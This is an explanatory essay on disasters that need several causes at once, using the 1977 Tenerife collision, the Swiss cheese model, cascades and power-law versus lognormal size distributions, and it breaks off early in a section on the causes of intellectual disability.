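# Disasters that need several causes at once, and what they imply about how large disasters are

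## What it means for a disaster to need several causes

Some disasters happen only when several things go wrong together, while others need just one thing to go badly enough. The difference affects how probable a disaster is, how large it can grow and whether smaller accidents are likely to come first. On 27 March 1977, two airliners collided at Los Rodeos airport on the Spanish island of Tenerife, in a much-studied disaster that had many causes. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history.

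A bomb exploded in the passenger terminal at Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, and the authorities, fearing a second one, closed that airport and sent much of its traffic to Los Rodeos, on Tenerife. According to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the waiting aircraft took up so much of the apron that departing aircraft could not use the parallel taxiway and had to taxi along the runway. Two of the departing aircraft were Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from Pan American. Low cloud then cut visibility from 2 or 3 kilometres to 300 metres in twelve minutes.

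The KLM aircraft turned around at the far end of the runway while the Pan Am aircraft was still rolling along it. The KLM captain had already begun to accelerate without clearance when his first officer radioed "we are now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that the aircraft was at the take-off position. The controller told KLM to stand by, but Pan Am radioed "we are still taxiing down the runway" at the same moment, and the resulting whistle made both messages hard to hear in the KLM cockpit. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was off the runway. The captain emphatically said yes, and about thirteen seconds later the aircraft collided.

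### Which of the conditions were necessary

One way to sort these conditions is to remove each in turn, leave the rest unchanged, and ask whether the aircraft would still have collided. The answers below are judgements, and some are more certain than others.

| Condition | Without it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb at Las Palmas | No collision: neither aircraft lands on Tenerife | Outside aviation altogether |
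| Diverted traffic | No collision | The bomb |
| Blocked taxiway | Almost certainly no collision: Pan Am has another route | The diverted traffic |
| Low cloud | Probably no collision: the crews see each other in time | The weather |
| Misunderstood and overlapping radio messages | Collision less likely, but still possible | Loose wording, bad timing and perhaps strain |
| Take-off without clearance | No collision | The captain's decision, under pressure from several of the above |

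The radio messages are the hardest cause to classify. A clear "stand by" might have stopped the take-off. But a later exchange between the tower and Pan Am did get through, and the captain dismissed the question it prompted from the flight engineer. So the bad radio contact made a collision more likely, but nobody can show that it was necessary.

Official investigators ranked the causes differently. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in the *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), named the KLM captain's conduct as the "fundamental cause" and held that the bomb, though it contributed, was not a "direct factor". Yet the bomb was as necessary as the take-off, since the collision would not have happened without either. Accounts also differ on the missed exit. The controller had told Pan Am to leave the runway at the third exit, and the crew taxied past it. The Spanish investigators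 thought this "not very relevant", because Pan Am never reported the runway clear. The Aviation Safety Network ends its statement of the probable cause with the Pan Am aircraft still on the runway because it had missed its exit. These accounts are compatible, because the Spanish report is mostly about who broke the rules, while the Aviation Safety Network describes what had to be true for the aircraft to meet.

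A condition can also be necessary for one particular collision but not for collisions of that kind. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in a 2020 paper on human extinction quoted in the EA Forum's *Compound existential risk*, wrote that the Tenerife accident "was only possible because" of the earlier terrorist attack. That is true of the collision on 27 March 1977, but not of runway collisions in general. The FAA lists as a related accident the 1991 collision of two aircraft on a runway at Los Angeles, which happened without a bombing at another airport. Estimating the probability of the next such disaster means considering the general kind, which usually has fewer strict requirements than an account of any one accident suggests.

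### The basic terms

Tenerife was a *conjunction*, a coincidence of several conditions that were all necessary for the outcome. A *dominant cause*, by contrast, is large enough to produce the outcome without unusual help from other causes. A bomb in an aircraft's hold is a dominant cause because it can kill everyone aboard even in clear weather and with perfect radio discipline. The KLM captain's take-off may have been the "fundamental" cause, but it was not a dominant one, because the same take-off on an empty runway would have led only to disciplinary action.

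Causes are *independent* when the presence of one does not change the probability of another. The chance that independent causes all occur is the product of their separate chances, which soon becomes tiny as causes are added. The bomb and the cloud were independent as far as anyone knows, but most of the other conditions were not. The bomb led to the diversion, which led to the blocked taxiway, so multiplying together small probabilities for all three would understate the chance of their occurring together.

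Independence can fail in two ways that matter here. In a *cascade*, each failure raises the chance or the size of the next, as when one airport's closure crowded another and the crowding forced aircraft to taxi on the runway. A *common cause* is one condition that makes several supposedly separate failures happen together. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998), in *Human Factors*, describe how the same afternoon wore on everyone involved. The KLM crew faced delay, uncertain weather and a strict legal limit on their working hours. The Pan Am crew had the same weather and had been on duty for eleven hours. The controllers were handling more traffic and larger aircraft than usual, in a second language. The three groups should have caught one another's mistakes, but they were all under strain at once, largely for the same reason.

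The remaining terms concern size. A *size distribution* describes how often outcomes of each size occur, whether analysts measure size in deaths, dollars or households without power. They usually draw it as a curve with size along the bottom and, up the side, the chance that an event is at least that large. Lewis (2010), in *Cause-and-Effect or Fooled by Randomness?*, uses landslides on a sand pile as an example, with a curve that passes through 20% at size 3. One landslide in five is therefore of size 3 or more. (It does not follow that one in five is of size 3 exactly, which is the usual misreading.)

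Such a curve can only fall or stay level as size increases, and the amount it falls between two sizes is the share of events between them. If the sand-pile curve drops from 20% at size 3 to 3% at size 10, then 17% of landslides are at least 3 but smaller than 10. The steeper the curve is over a range of sizes, the more events fall in that range. A curve that stays level through the middle and drops only at the far right therefore describes small mishaps and rare catastrophes, with almost nothing between them. Some curves show events per year on the vertical axis instead of a share of events, and their left end shows how often events of any size happen.

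The *tail* is the right-hand end of the curve, where the largest and rarest events are. In a *heavy tail*, the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows, so very large events are less rare than a bell curve would suggest. A *power law* is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding size *x* is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power, so doubling the size always divides the chance by the same number, whether from 10 deaths to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

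### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known account of how causes combine to produce a disaster comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argued that disasters such as Chernobyl came from an "adverse conjunction" of causes, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Some were active failures, which are errors with immediate effects made by pilots, operators and others at the front line. Others were latent failures, such as a poor design or a bad management decision, which can lie dormant for years until a local trigger exposes them.

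According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the drawing of this idea began on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a row of overlapping planes and James Reason added holes. Rob Lee later suggested turning the planes into slices of cheese. In the version for doctors in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), each slice is a defence and each hole is a weakness in it. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm normally follows only when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all. Tenerife fits this picture well, with a separate taxiway, the crews' eyesight, the clearance procedure and the second opinion of the other crew members as four slices.

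Disasters in well-defended systems tend to involve several failures at once. As Cook (1998) wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail*, "Catastrophe requires multiple failures". Engineers have already built defences against the single failures they could foresee, so the accidents that remain are mostly combinations.

The Swiss cheese model omits two things that matter for estimating risk. It doesn't represent the size of a disaster, so a collision that kills five people looks the same as one that kills 583. It also doesn't specify whether the holes tend to open together. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes them as opening and closing at random, which may lead readers to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page on AHRQ PSNet from the US agency for healthcare quality, warns against that reading with the example of surgery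 on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals try to prevent this by labelling X-rays, marking the patient's skin and reviewing the records before the operation. In an emergency, all of these checks may fail together because the technologist is in a hurry, the patient is unconscious and the surgeon has never met the patient.

Checks can fail together much more often when their failures share a cause, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of three checks fails in one operation in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million operations. Suppose instead that the checks fail only in emergencies, that one operation in fifty is an emergency, and that each check then independently has a 50% chance of failing. Each check still fails once in a hundred operations overall, so an auditor who looked at them one by one would notice no difference, but all three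 now fail together once in 400 operations.

The model is popular, but many people who know it may understand it poorly. Perneger asked 85 healthcare-quality professionals who said they knew the model well to judge 23 statements about it that could be marked right or wrong. They judged 15.3 correctly on average, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing, and fewer than a third recognised that a front-line error is one of the holes. The respondents had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

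### Intermediate events and near misses

People who look for warnings of a disaster often confuse intermediate events with near misses. An *intermediate event* does moderate harm, between the everyday and the catastrophic. A *near miss*, which reactor analysts call a precursor, is an occasion when some but not all of the conditions for a disaster were present and little harm followed. If the KLM aircraft had clipped the Pan Am tail at walking pace and injured a dozen people, that would have been an intermediate event. It would have been a near miss if the cloud had parted in time for the captain to brake, since all but one of the conditions would have been present and nobody would have been hurt.

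A small near miss took place at Tenerife before the collision. About half a minute before the KLM aircraft began its take-off roll, the first officer told the captain to wait because they had no air traffic clearance. The captain agreed and had the first officer ask for it. Probably no one would have written this down if the collision had not followed.

When harm requires several conditions at once, having all but one of them may do no damage, so such a system could produce many near misses and hardly any intermediate events. Reason thought well-protected technology was like this, with very few unsafe acts causing damage or injury and a "vanishingly small" chance that an isolated one gets through every defence. A clean injury record is then weak evidence of safety. A count of near misses would be more useful, but collecting one requires actively looking for them.

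### Counting causes after the event

Having several causes does not set disasters apart from lesser events. Any accident can look like a conjunction afterwards, because every event has many preconditions and an investigator can go on listing them. Larouzee and Le Coze note Reason's view that investigators will find latent conditions in almost any accident, and more of them the deeper they look. Reason reported in 1990 that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had traced 180 significant events at nuclear plants to 387 root causes. That is a little over two causes per event, and none of those events was a meltdown.

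The list of causes also depends on who draws it up. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore its results. Interests also affect the list. In the months after Tenerife, according to an interview in Smithsonian Magazine, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States each tended to shift blame away from themselves, and the Dutch government pointed to Pan Am's missed exit.

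A list of contributing factors does not show that all of them were needed. Better evidence comes from counting how often the same factors occur together without an accident, and how often accidents of the same kind occur without those factors. *Causal factors and configuration paths for chemical occupational accidents* (2026) provides some of this evidence by searching 154 chemical accidents in China for recurring combinations of causes, but accidents alone cannot show how often the same combinations occurred harmlessly. Reason set a harder standard for his own theory, writing that the idea of latent failures would have no value if analysts could identify them only in retrospect.

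Comparing different kinds of disaster fairly means answering four questions. The first is whether the outcome needs all of the causes, each cause adds a little, or one alone is enough. The second is whether the causes are independent or linked by a common cause or a cascade. The third is what intermediate events or near misses to expect if that account is right, and the fourth is what people actually observed. The question of how the causes combine comes first because the same causes can produce very different curves depending on whether they add or multiply.

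## How the way causes combine sets the distribution of sizes

Suppose a loss has five causes, and each independently contributes either 1 or 10 with equal chance. If the contributions add, the average loss is 27.5 and the worst is 50. If they multiply, the average is about 5,033 and the worst is 100,000. If harm occurs only when all five are 10, nothing happens 31 times out of 32. The causes are the same in all three cases, so the way they combine accounts for the differences in how large the worst losses are, how often moderate ones occur and how much warning people get.

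### Causes that add

When many small, independent contributions add up, the total follows a bell curve, almost regardless of what the individual contributions look like. If you toss 100 coins and count each head as one unit of damage, the total averages 50, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread, written as sigma) of 5. The total is between 40 and 60 about 96 times in 100, 65 or more about once in 570 attempts, and 80 or more about once in 1.8 billion.

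If the contributions are not independent and one condition raises many of them together, as falling house prices did with mortgage defaults, large totals are far more common than the bell curve implies. A sum can also produce a yes-or-no outcome if harm starts only above some level, as in the threshold model of disease.

A total can be surprisingly large because many of its parts are somewhat large or because one part is enormous. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart imagine a class of fifty students whose heights add up to more than 310 feet and whose Twitter followers add up to just over half a million, both far more than one would expect. The total height is probably large because many of the students are somewhat tall (the basketball team may be taking the class), and the total number of followers because one student is a celebrity. Nair and colleagues call the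 first pattern the *conspiracy principle* and the second the *catastrophe principle*, also known as the principle of a single big jump.

Both principles can be defined exactly with one ratio. For several independent, non-negative losses from the same distribution, it is the probability that the largest loss exceeds some level *t*, divided by the probability that their sum exceeds *t*. The ratio can't be more than 1, because one loss above *t* already puts the sum above *t*. Under the conspiracy principle, the ratio approaches 0 as *t* grows, so a total above a very high *t* almost never includes a single loss above *t*. Under the catastrophe principle, the ratio approaches 1, so nearly every such total includes one.

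The difference appears even with only two losses, each averaging 2. If the losses follow an exponential distribution, one of them exceeds 20 by itself in only 18% of the cases where their sum exceeds 20. For a threshold of 100, the figure is 4%. If they follow a power law with exponent 2, the figures are 81% and 96%.

Earthquake deaths fit the second pattern. Nair and colleagues cite an estimate of 320,627 deaths worldwide in 2010, of which about 316,000 came from a single earthquake in Haiti. The next year, one earthquake off Japan caused 20,896 of 22,053 deaths. The death toll in both years depended little on the number of earthquakes.

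Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes the same point by comparing one large deviation with two that are half as large. On a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 3 sigma is 0.00135, so the chance of exceeding it twice in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of exceeding 6 sigma once is about 1 in a billion. Two 3-sigma events are therefore about 1,850 times as likely as one 6-sigma event. The ratio grows with the size of the deviations, and two 4-sigma events are about 1.6 million times as likely as one 8-sigma event.

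Under a power law with exponent 2, the chance of exceeding any size *x* above 1 is 1/*x*². The chance of one event above 20 is 1 in 400, while the chance of two above 10 is 1 in 10,000, so the single large event is 25 times likelier. The ratio rises to 2,500 for one event above 200 against two above 100, but it falls to 1 for one event above 4 against two above 2, and at smaller sizes the pair is likelier. So even with a heavy tail, only very large totals are likely to come from a single event.

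Taleb concedes that the comparison is simplified. A strict version would compare two events of the smaller size with one event of double the size and one ordinary event, in either order. Counting both orders halves the 1,850 and doubles the 25, but doesn't change the conclusion. Nair and colleagues also describe some light-tailed distributions that break the conspiracy principle and some heavy-tailed ones that break the catastrophe principle, though the common distributions all behave as expected.

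These results bear on whether extreme events usually have many causes. The economist Scott Sumner argued that they do, citing Italy's high death rate from Covid, the Great Depression and Bob Beamon's record long jump of 1968. Cunningham (2026), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, replies that they typically have one. The other competitors also had the following wind, fast runway and thin Mexico City air that Beamon's critics pointed to, but they did not come close to his distance. Cunningham is less sure about Italy and the Depression.

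Cunningham argues that a heavy-tailed total must have at least one heavy-tailed component. This is true when causes add, but not when they multiply. The causes at Tenerife did not add, since low cloud and a blocked taxiway do not each contribute some number of deaths.

### Causes that multiply

Wierman shows in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* that the product of two light-tailed factors can be heavy-tailed. Suppose the factors are independent and exponential, each with an average of 1. Their product exceeds 100 whenever both factors exceed 10, which happens about twice in a billion trials. A single factor exceeds 100 only about 4 times in 10⁴⁴ trials, so looking at either factor alone would give no reason to consider outcomes of 100.

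When a loss is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Sums of many independent terms follow a bell curve, so the logarithm of the loss does too, which means the loss has a *lognormal* distribution. This result is sometimes called Gibrat's law, after Robert Gibrat, who studied the growth of firms in the 1930s. It holds under weak conditions on the factors, and Nair and colleagues stress that the factors can be extremely light-tailed while the limit is still heavy-tailed.

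The five causes from the beginning show how multiplication affects the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability.

| Causes at 10 | Chance | Loss if they multiply | Share of expected loss | Loss if they add | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 1 | under 0.1% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5/32 | 10 | under 0.1% | 14 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 10/32 | 100 | 0.6% | 23 | 26.1% |
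| 3 | 10/32 | 1,000 | 6.2% | 32 | 36.4% |
| 4 | 5/32 | 10,000 | 31.0% | 41 | 23.3% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 100,000 | 62.1% | 50 | 5.7% |

When the causes multiply, the worst outcome has a probability of only 1 in 32 but accounts for about 62% of the expected loss. Intermediate losses of 100 or 1,000 occur in 20 cases out of 32 but account for very little of the expected loss. An analyst with ten recorded losses has a 73% chance of never having seen the worst outcome. In that case, the expected average of the ten losses is about 1,970, less than half the true expected loss.

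The way causes combine also affects how much prevention helps. Holding any one of the five factors at 1 cuts the expected loss by 82% if the causes multiply but by only 16% if they add. When they multiply, it hardly matters which factor people control, so the cheapest one to fix may be a better target than the one that seems most to blame.

How heavy the tail seems in practice depends on how much the factors vary. If each factor is either 1 or 1.1 instead of 1 or 10, the worst outcome accounts for about 4% of the expected loss, only slightly more than its 3% probability. Taleb calls the lognormal one of the strangest things in statistics because it looks thin-tailed when its variance is low and very heavy-tailed when its variance is high. The lognormal is also only an approximation to a product of a few factors. It has no upper limit, whereas five factors that never exceed 10 cannot produce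 a loss above 100,000.

Adding a lower limit to the multiplication turns the lognormal into a power law. Suppose a quantity doubles with probability 1/5 and halves with probability 4/5 at each step, but can never fall below 1. After a long time, the chance of finding it at 2 or more is 1/4, at 4 or more 1/16, and at 8 or more 1/64. Each doubling of size divides the chance by four, which is a power law with exponent 2. Nair and colleagues prove the general version for quantities that tend to shrink but sometimes grow. If *Y* is the random factor, the exponent is the positive number *s* for which the average of *Y*ˢ equals 1. In this example, *s* = 2 gives an average of (1/5 × 4) + (4/5 × 1/4) = 1. Such lower limits are common, and a minimum wage is one example.

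One process can move from light tails to heavy ones without any change in the kind of randomness it contains. Biswas, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe*, show this in a model that they drew from measurements of bacterial cells. The size of each new cell depends on the size of its predecessor, times a carry-over strength, times a random factor, which in their simulations lies between 0.5 and 2. (There is also a constant that keeps sizes from shrinking away.)

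If the carry-over strength is below 0.5, even the largest random factor cannot amplify a deviation, and sizes stay under a fixed ceiling. Above 0.5, a power-law tail appears, though just above 0.5 it is so thin that it would be hard to detect. The tail's exponent is about 5.5 at a strength of 0.89 and about 1.5 at 0.985. Beyond about 1.03, sizes grow without limit. According to Biswas and colleagues, real bacteria stay below the 0.5 threshold.

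### Conditions that must all hold

In a strict conjunction, partial bad luck does no damage. Let harm require *n* independent conditions, each present with probability *p*. All of them hold with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that one particular condition is missing while the others hold is *p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*), and any of the *n* could be the missing one. Dividing by *p*ⁿ gives the number of near misses, in the narrow sense of occasions that lack a single condition, for every disaster:

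*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If a disaster needs five independent conditions, each with a 10% chance of being present, then 100,000 occasions will produce on average one disaster, 45 occasions with exactly four of the conditions and 810 with exactly three. A record of harm would include only the disaster, because the other occasions caused none.

A long run of near misses can also pass without a disaster. In this example, about one disaster is expected for every 45 near misses, but there is still a 37% chance that 45 near misses pass without one. People who have lived through dozens of near misses may reasonably feel that the system copes well, even though those near misses are evidence of the risk.

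The conditions need not be equally likely. Each adds (1 − *p*)/*p* near misses per disaster, where *p* is its own probability. If four conditions each have a 50% chance and the fifth has a chance of 1 in 1,000, there are 1,003 near misses for every disaster, and 999 of them lack only the fifth condition. Those 999 would probably look like normal operation to the people involved.

A common cause can greatly lower the ratio of near misses to disasters. In the earlier hospital example, each of three checks fails in one operation in a hundred. If the failures are independent, exactly two checks fail 297 times for every time that all three do. If the failures happen only in emergencies, when each check has a 50% chance of failing, the ratio is 3 to 1. The hospital with the common cause has more near misses overall, but far fewer per disaster. So if someone has counted both near misses and disasters,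 a low ratio is a sign that the conditions are not independent.

The combination of causes determines whether a disaster happens, but something else usually determines its size. At Tenerife, several causes combined to produce the collision, but the number of deaths depended partly on how many people were aboard. If a disaster's severity is independent of the conditions that led to it, the chance of exceeding any given size is *p*ⁿ times the chance that a disaster, once it happens, exceeds that size. Adding another independent safeguard that fails one time in ten then makes disasters of every size a tenth as likely and leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged.

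A gap between small mishaps and catastrophes therefore appears only if disasters need several causes at once, every disaster that has all its causes is large, and incomplete combinations do no harm. If four of five necessary causes already do some damage together, medium-sized events will also occur.

### Cascades

Reaching the fifth stage of a cascade also requires several things to go wrong, but each stage does damage on the way. Let an initial failure cause a loss of 1. With probability *b* it reaches the next level, which multiplies the loss by *L*, and the same happens at every level after that. The loss reaches *L*ᵏ only if the cascade continues *k* times, so

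P(loss ≥ *L*ᵏ) = *b*ᵏ

To turn this into a statement about size, write *x* for *L*ᵏ. Then *k* = ln *x* / ln *L*. Substituting this into *b*ᵏ, and using the fact that *b*ᵏ is the exponential of *k* ln *b*, gives

P(loss ≥ *x*) = *x*⁻ᵃ, where *a* = |ln *b*| / ln *L*

That is a power law, though the probability falls only at sizes 1, *L*, *L*² and so on. The tail is heavier when the cascade is more likely to continue or when each level multiplies the damage by more. The rule about the average of *Y*ˢ gives the same exponent if we treat the end of a cascade as multiplication by zero, because the condition is then *b* × *L*ˢ = 1.

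If a cascade has a 0.1 chance of continuing at each level (*b* = 0.1) and each further level multiplies the loss by 10 (*L* = 10), the exponent is 1. Out of 1,000 cascades, about 900 stop at a loss of 1, 90 at 10 and 9 at 100, and one reaches 1,000 or more. Each of the first three groups does 900 units of damage in total. Every further level adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the average loss in the model is infinite. This happens whenever *b* × *L* is at least 1.

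A real cascade runs out of things to damage, and the average loss depends on that limit. The average is 3.7 if losses stop at 1,000 and 6.4 if they stop at a million. Someone estimating the average would need to know how large an event can get, but the largest events have the least data.

This cascade and the five-condition conjunction both need five steps, each with a 10% chance, so each produces its worst outcome once in 100,000 occasions. But for every cascade that reaches 100,000, about 9 stop at 10,000, 90 at 1,000 and 900 at 100. For every disaster the conjunction produces, there are about 45 near misses, which do no damage. Whether smaller disasters precede a large one therefore depends on whether the steps do harm when only some of them occur, and can't be determined from the number of steps alone.

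*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) uses a version in which the damage from successive levels adds up. If each level does more damage than the last, the losses follow a power law with the same exponent as before. If each level does the same damage, the losses follow an exponential distribution. If each level does less damage than the last, there is a maximum loss. For example, if each level does half the damage of the one before, the total can never exceed twice the damage of the initial failure.

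Small errors in *b* and *L* change the exponent greatly when *b* is close to 1 and *L* is only slightly above it. Raising *b* from 0.90 to 0.95 and *L* from 1.05 to 1.10 lowers the exponent from about 2.2 to 0.54. Far out in the tail, a loss ten times larger is about 144 times rarer with the first pair of values, but only 3.5 times rarer with the second. Sornette and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to *b* being near its critical value of 1, as they think is typical of systems that people have optimised. An engineer who misjudged each step by about 5% could therefore be badly wrong about the worst accidents even if their estimates for ordinary ones were nearly right.

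The assumption that *b* stays constant is a strong one. If responders become more effective as an event grows, so that the chance of continuing halves at each level from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, a loss of 1,000 becomes eight times rarer than if the chance had stayed at 0.1. If control fails completely beyond some level, nearly every cascade that gets that far will run to its limit, so few events will fall between the moderate sizes and the largest. One failure may also set off several others at once, which requires the theory of branching processes.

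Multiplying a fixed number of variable factors gives a roughly lognormal distribution. If the number of factors also varies at random, as in a cascade, the result can be a power law. In *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, Mitzenmacher found that the two distributions "connect quite naturally" and that several then-recent models had antecedents in other fields decades earlier.

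### A dominant cause

When one cause is enough to produce a disaster, the sizes of disasters largely follow the distribution of that cause. For example, ordinary accidents in a factory might cost about 10 each, while one accident in a thousand is a boiler explosion that costs about 1,000. The share of accidents larger than a given size then falls to 0.1% just above 10, stays level until near 1,000, and drops to zero. A plot of how many accidents occur at each size would show two separate bumps. More data on the ordinary accidents would not help estimate how often the boiler explodes or how much an explosion costs.

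Other dominant causes vary enormously in strength, and so do their effects. If the strength of a cause follows a power law and losses are proportional to it, losses follow the same power law. Weaker instances of the cause then produce intermediate events at every scale.

Lesser causes can still matter a lot in such a case. Suppose the dominant cause has an exponent of 1, and poor construction multiplies the loss by ten in half of the places it strikes. Large losses are then 5.5 times as likely as they would be with good construction everywhere, but the exponent is still 1. Nair and colleagues include the general result as an exercise: when an independent factor with a lighter tail multiplies a power-law cause, it multiplies the probability of large losses by a constant and doesn't change the exponent. A loss curve with the same exponent as the dominant cause is therefore not evidence that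 the other causes are unimportant.

### Why the shape does not identify the causes

Inferring causes from a size curve is much harder than deriving the curve from its causes. If the boiler is replaced by three independent conditions that each have a one-in-ten chance and together cause a loss of about 1,000, they coincide once in a thousand times, so the size curve is exactly the same. But the three conditions also produce 27 near misses for each disaster, and none of these appear in the record of losses. Similarly, a cascade with *b* = 0.1 and *L* = 10 gives almost the same curve as a dominant cause with a power law of exponent 1.

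| Record of losses | Causes that could produce it | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Many small contributions, or one cause that varies little | How much the total changes without a given cause |
| Small mishaps, a gap, then disasters | A conjunction, a separate dominant cause, or a cascade that becomes uncontrollable | Near misses, and the early stages of past disasters |
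| Lognormal | A product of several factors, or one cause with a lognormal strength | Separate measurements of each factor |
| Power law | A cascade, a product with a floor, a dominant cause with a power law, or a mixture of different populations | The sequence of failures within each event, and separate curves for each population |

Mixtures are easy to overlook. Researchers had long described the distances people travel with a power law, and many attributed it to the way individuals move. In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, Ferres and Gonçalves (2026) argue that trips within a neighbourhood, a city or a region are each roughly lognormal, and that pooling them produces the apparent power law. They examined 2.1 billion movements by 4.4 million mobile-phone users in Chile before and during the Covid lockdowns.

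The most direct evidence comes from samples of equal size. A test rejected the power law for 53% of individual users but for only 17% of samples drawn from the whole population. With two million trips, the test rejected it at 97 to 98% of the distance thresholds tried. The lognormal is not exact either, and neither model passed an absolute test of fit for more than 95% of individual users' records. The main result still matters for disaster statistics, because a database that pools small workplace accidents with industrial explosions could show a power law that neither kind of accident follows.

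Telling whether a distribution is a power law takes more data than most disaster records contain. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated artificial samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on a plot with logarithmic scales, the traditional sign of a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, their test could not rule out a power law for any of them.

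They then examined 24 real data sets. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but they judged the case for it truly convincing in only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. Even there they could not rule out a lognormal. They could rule it out for only one data set, the sizes of files that people downloaded from the web, and those did not fit a power law either. Either distribution was plausible for deaths in wars, deaths in terrorist attacks and the number of customers affected by blackouts. The fit applies only above a minimum size, which left 70 wars, 547 attacks and 59 blackouts.

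Power laws and lognormals are hard to tell apart partly because they are mathematically related. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) explains that the lognormal approaches a power law as its spread grows without bound. The best-fitting lognormal therefore always fits a sample at least as well as the best-fitting power law, and an analyst has to test whether it fits better by more than its extra flexibility would explain. Very large samples create the opposite problem, because with enough data a test will reject any idealised distribution.

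*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study of cyber-insurance losses, warns against fitting a power law with a least-squares straight line, because the few points in the tail fluctuate widely and analysts often include smaller losses that don't follow it.

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the distribution is a pure power law. *Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America* (2026), on government debt crises, tests only whether the data are too heavy-tailed for a bell curve or an exponential. If they are, that is often enough to show that a standard risk model is unsafe.

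But the distinction matters a great deal for extrapolating beyond the largest event on record. The table below compares a power law of exponent 1 with a lognormal that matches its chances of exceeding 10 and of exceeding 100.

| Size | Chance of exceeding it, power law | Chance of exceeding it, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
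| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 26 billion |

An analyst with 100 events would expect only one to exceed a size of 100, and the two curves are nearly identical between 10 and 100. At a size of one million, their predictions differ by a factor of about 26,000. When the data can't distinguish between two distributions, Clauset and colleagues advise researchers to ask whether a mechanism favours one of them. For disasters, that means finding out whether the causes add, multiply, coincide or trigger one another.

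## Intellectual disability: many small causes and single large ones

Intellectual disability can result from many small causes together or from a single large one, and researchers have measured both kinds on one scale of test scores in more than a million pairs of siblings. This report compares it with accidents and financial crises only for that reason, and does not imply that a disabled person's life is a disaster.

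Intellectual disability is a lifelong limit on reasoning, learning and everyday functioning that begins in childhood. Clinicians usually look for difficulty in daily life and an IQ below about 70, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Most people with the diagnosis have a mild form, and some of them live independently. In the severe and profound forms, IQ is below about 35. The evidence mostly favours the view that severe disability has separate causes, rather than being the far end of the same curve as mild disability, produced by an unusually bad total of the same small causes. However, mild and severe disability overlap more than researchers first thought.

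### Liability and the threshold

The *liability-threshold model* is the standard account of how many small causes produce a yes-or-no condition. Everyone has some liability to a condition, which is the sum of many genetic and environmental effects. Because it is a sum, liability follows a bell curve, and people whose liability exceeds a threshold have the condition. Visscher and Wray (2016), in *Concepts and Misconceptions about the Polygenic Additive Model Applied to Disease*, trace the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who used it in 1934 to explain why some guinea pigs have extra toes. Douglas Falconer developed it for human disease in 1965. About ten genes are enough to give something close to a bell curve.

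Curnow and Smith (1975), in *Multifactorial Models for Familial Diseases in Man*, agreed that a sharp threshold may seem biologically implausible, but showed that a model in which risk rises gradually with liability is mathematically equivalent to one with a threshold. For intellectual disability, the threshold is partly a convention, because clinicians chose an IQ of 70 as the cutoff. The case is unusually informative because IQ tests measure something close to the liability itself, whereas nobody can directly measure a healthy person's liability to schizophrenia.

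The model predicts how often a condition recurs among relatives. Suppose the condition affects 1% of people, so the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the population's average liability. The average affected person is then 2.67 standard deviations above the population average. If genes account for 80% of the variation, and siblings share half of that, the average sibling of an affected person is 0.4 × 2.67, or about 1.07, standard deviations above it. Roughly 9% of these siblings cross the threshold, nine times the usual risk.

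The risks within a family are different when a single gene is the cause. If one parent has a condition caused by a dominant variant (a version of a gene that has its effect in a single copy), each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant. If the condition requires a damaged copy of the gene from each parent, each child of two carriers has a 25% chance of having the condition. If the cause is a new mutation that arose in one egg or sperm and that neither parent has, siblings have about the same risk as anyone else.

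The clearest way to tell the explanations apart is to compare severe cases with mild ones. Curnow and Smith point out that under the threshold model, relatives' risk increases with the severity of the affected person's condition, because a severely affected person must have an extreme liability and relatives share part of it. If severe intellectual disability is only a more extreme version of the mild kind, the siblings of severely disabled people should have lower IQ scores than the siblings of mildly disabled people. If severe disability usually comes from new mutations, the siblings of severely disabled people should have ordinary scores.

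### How the sibling test works

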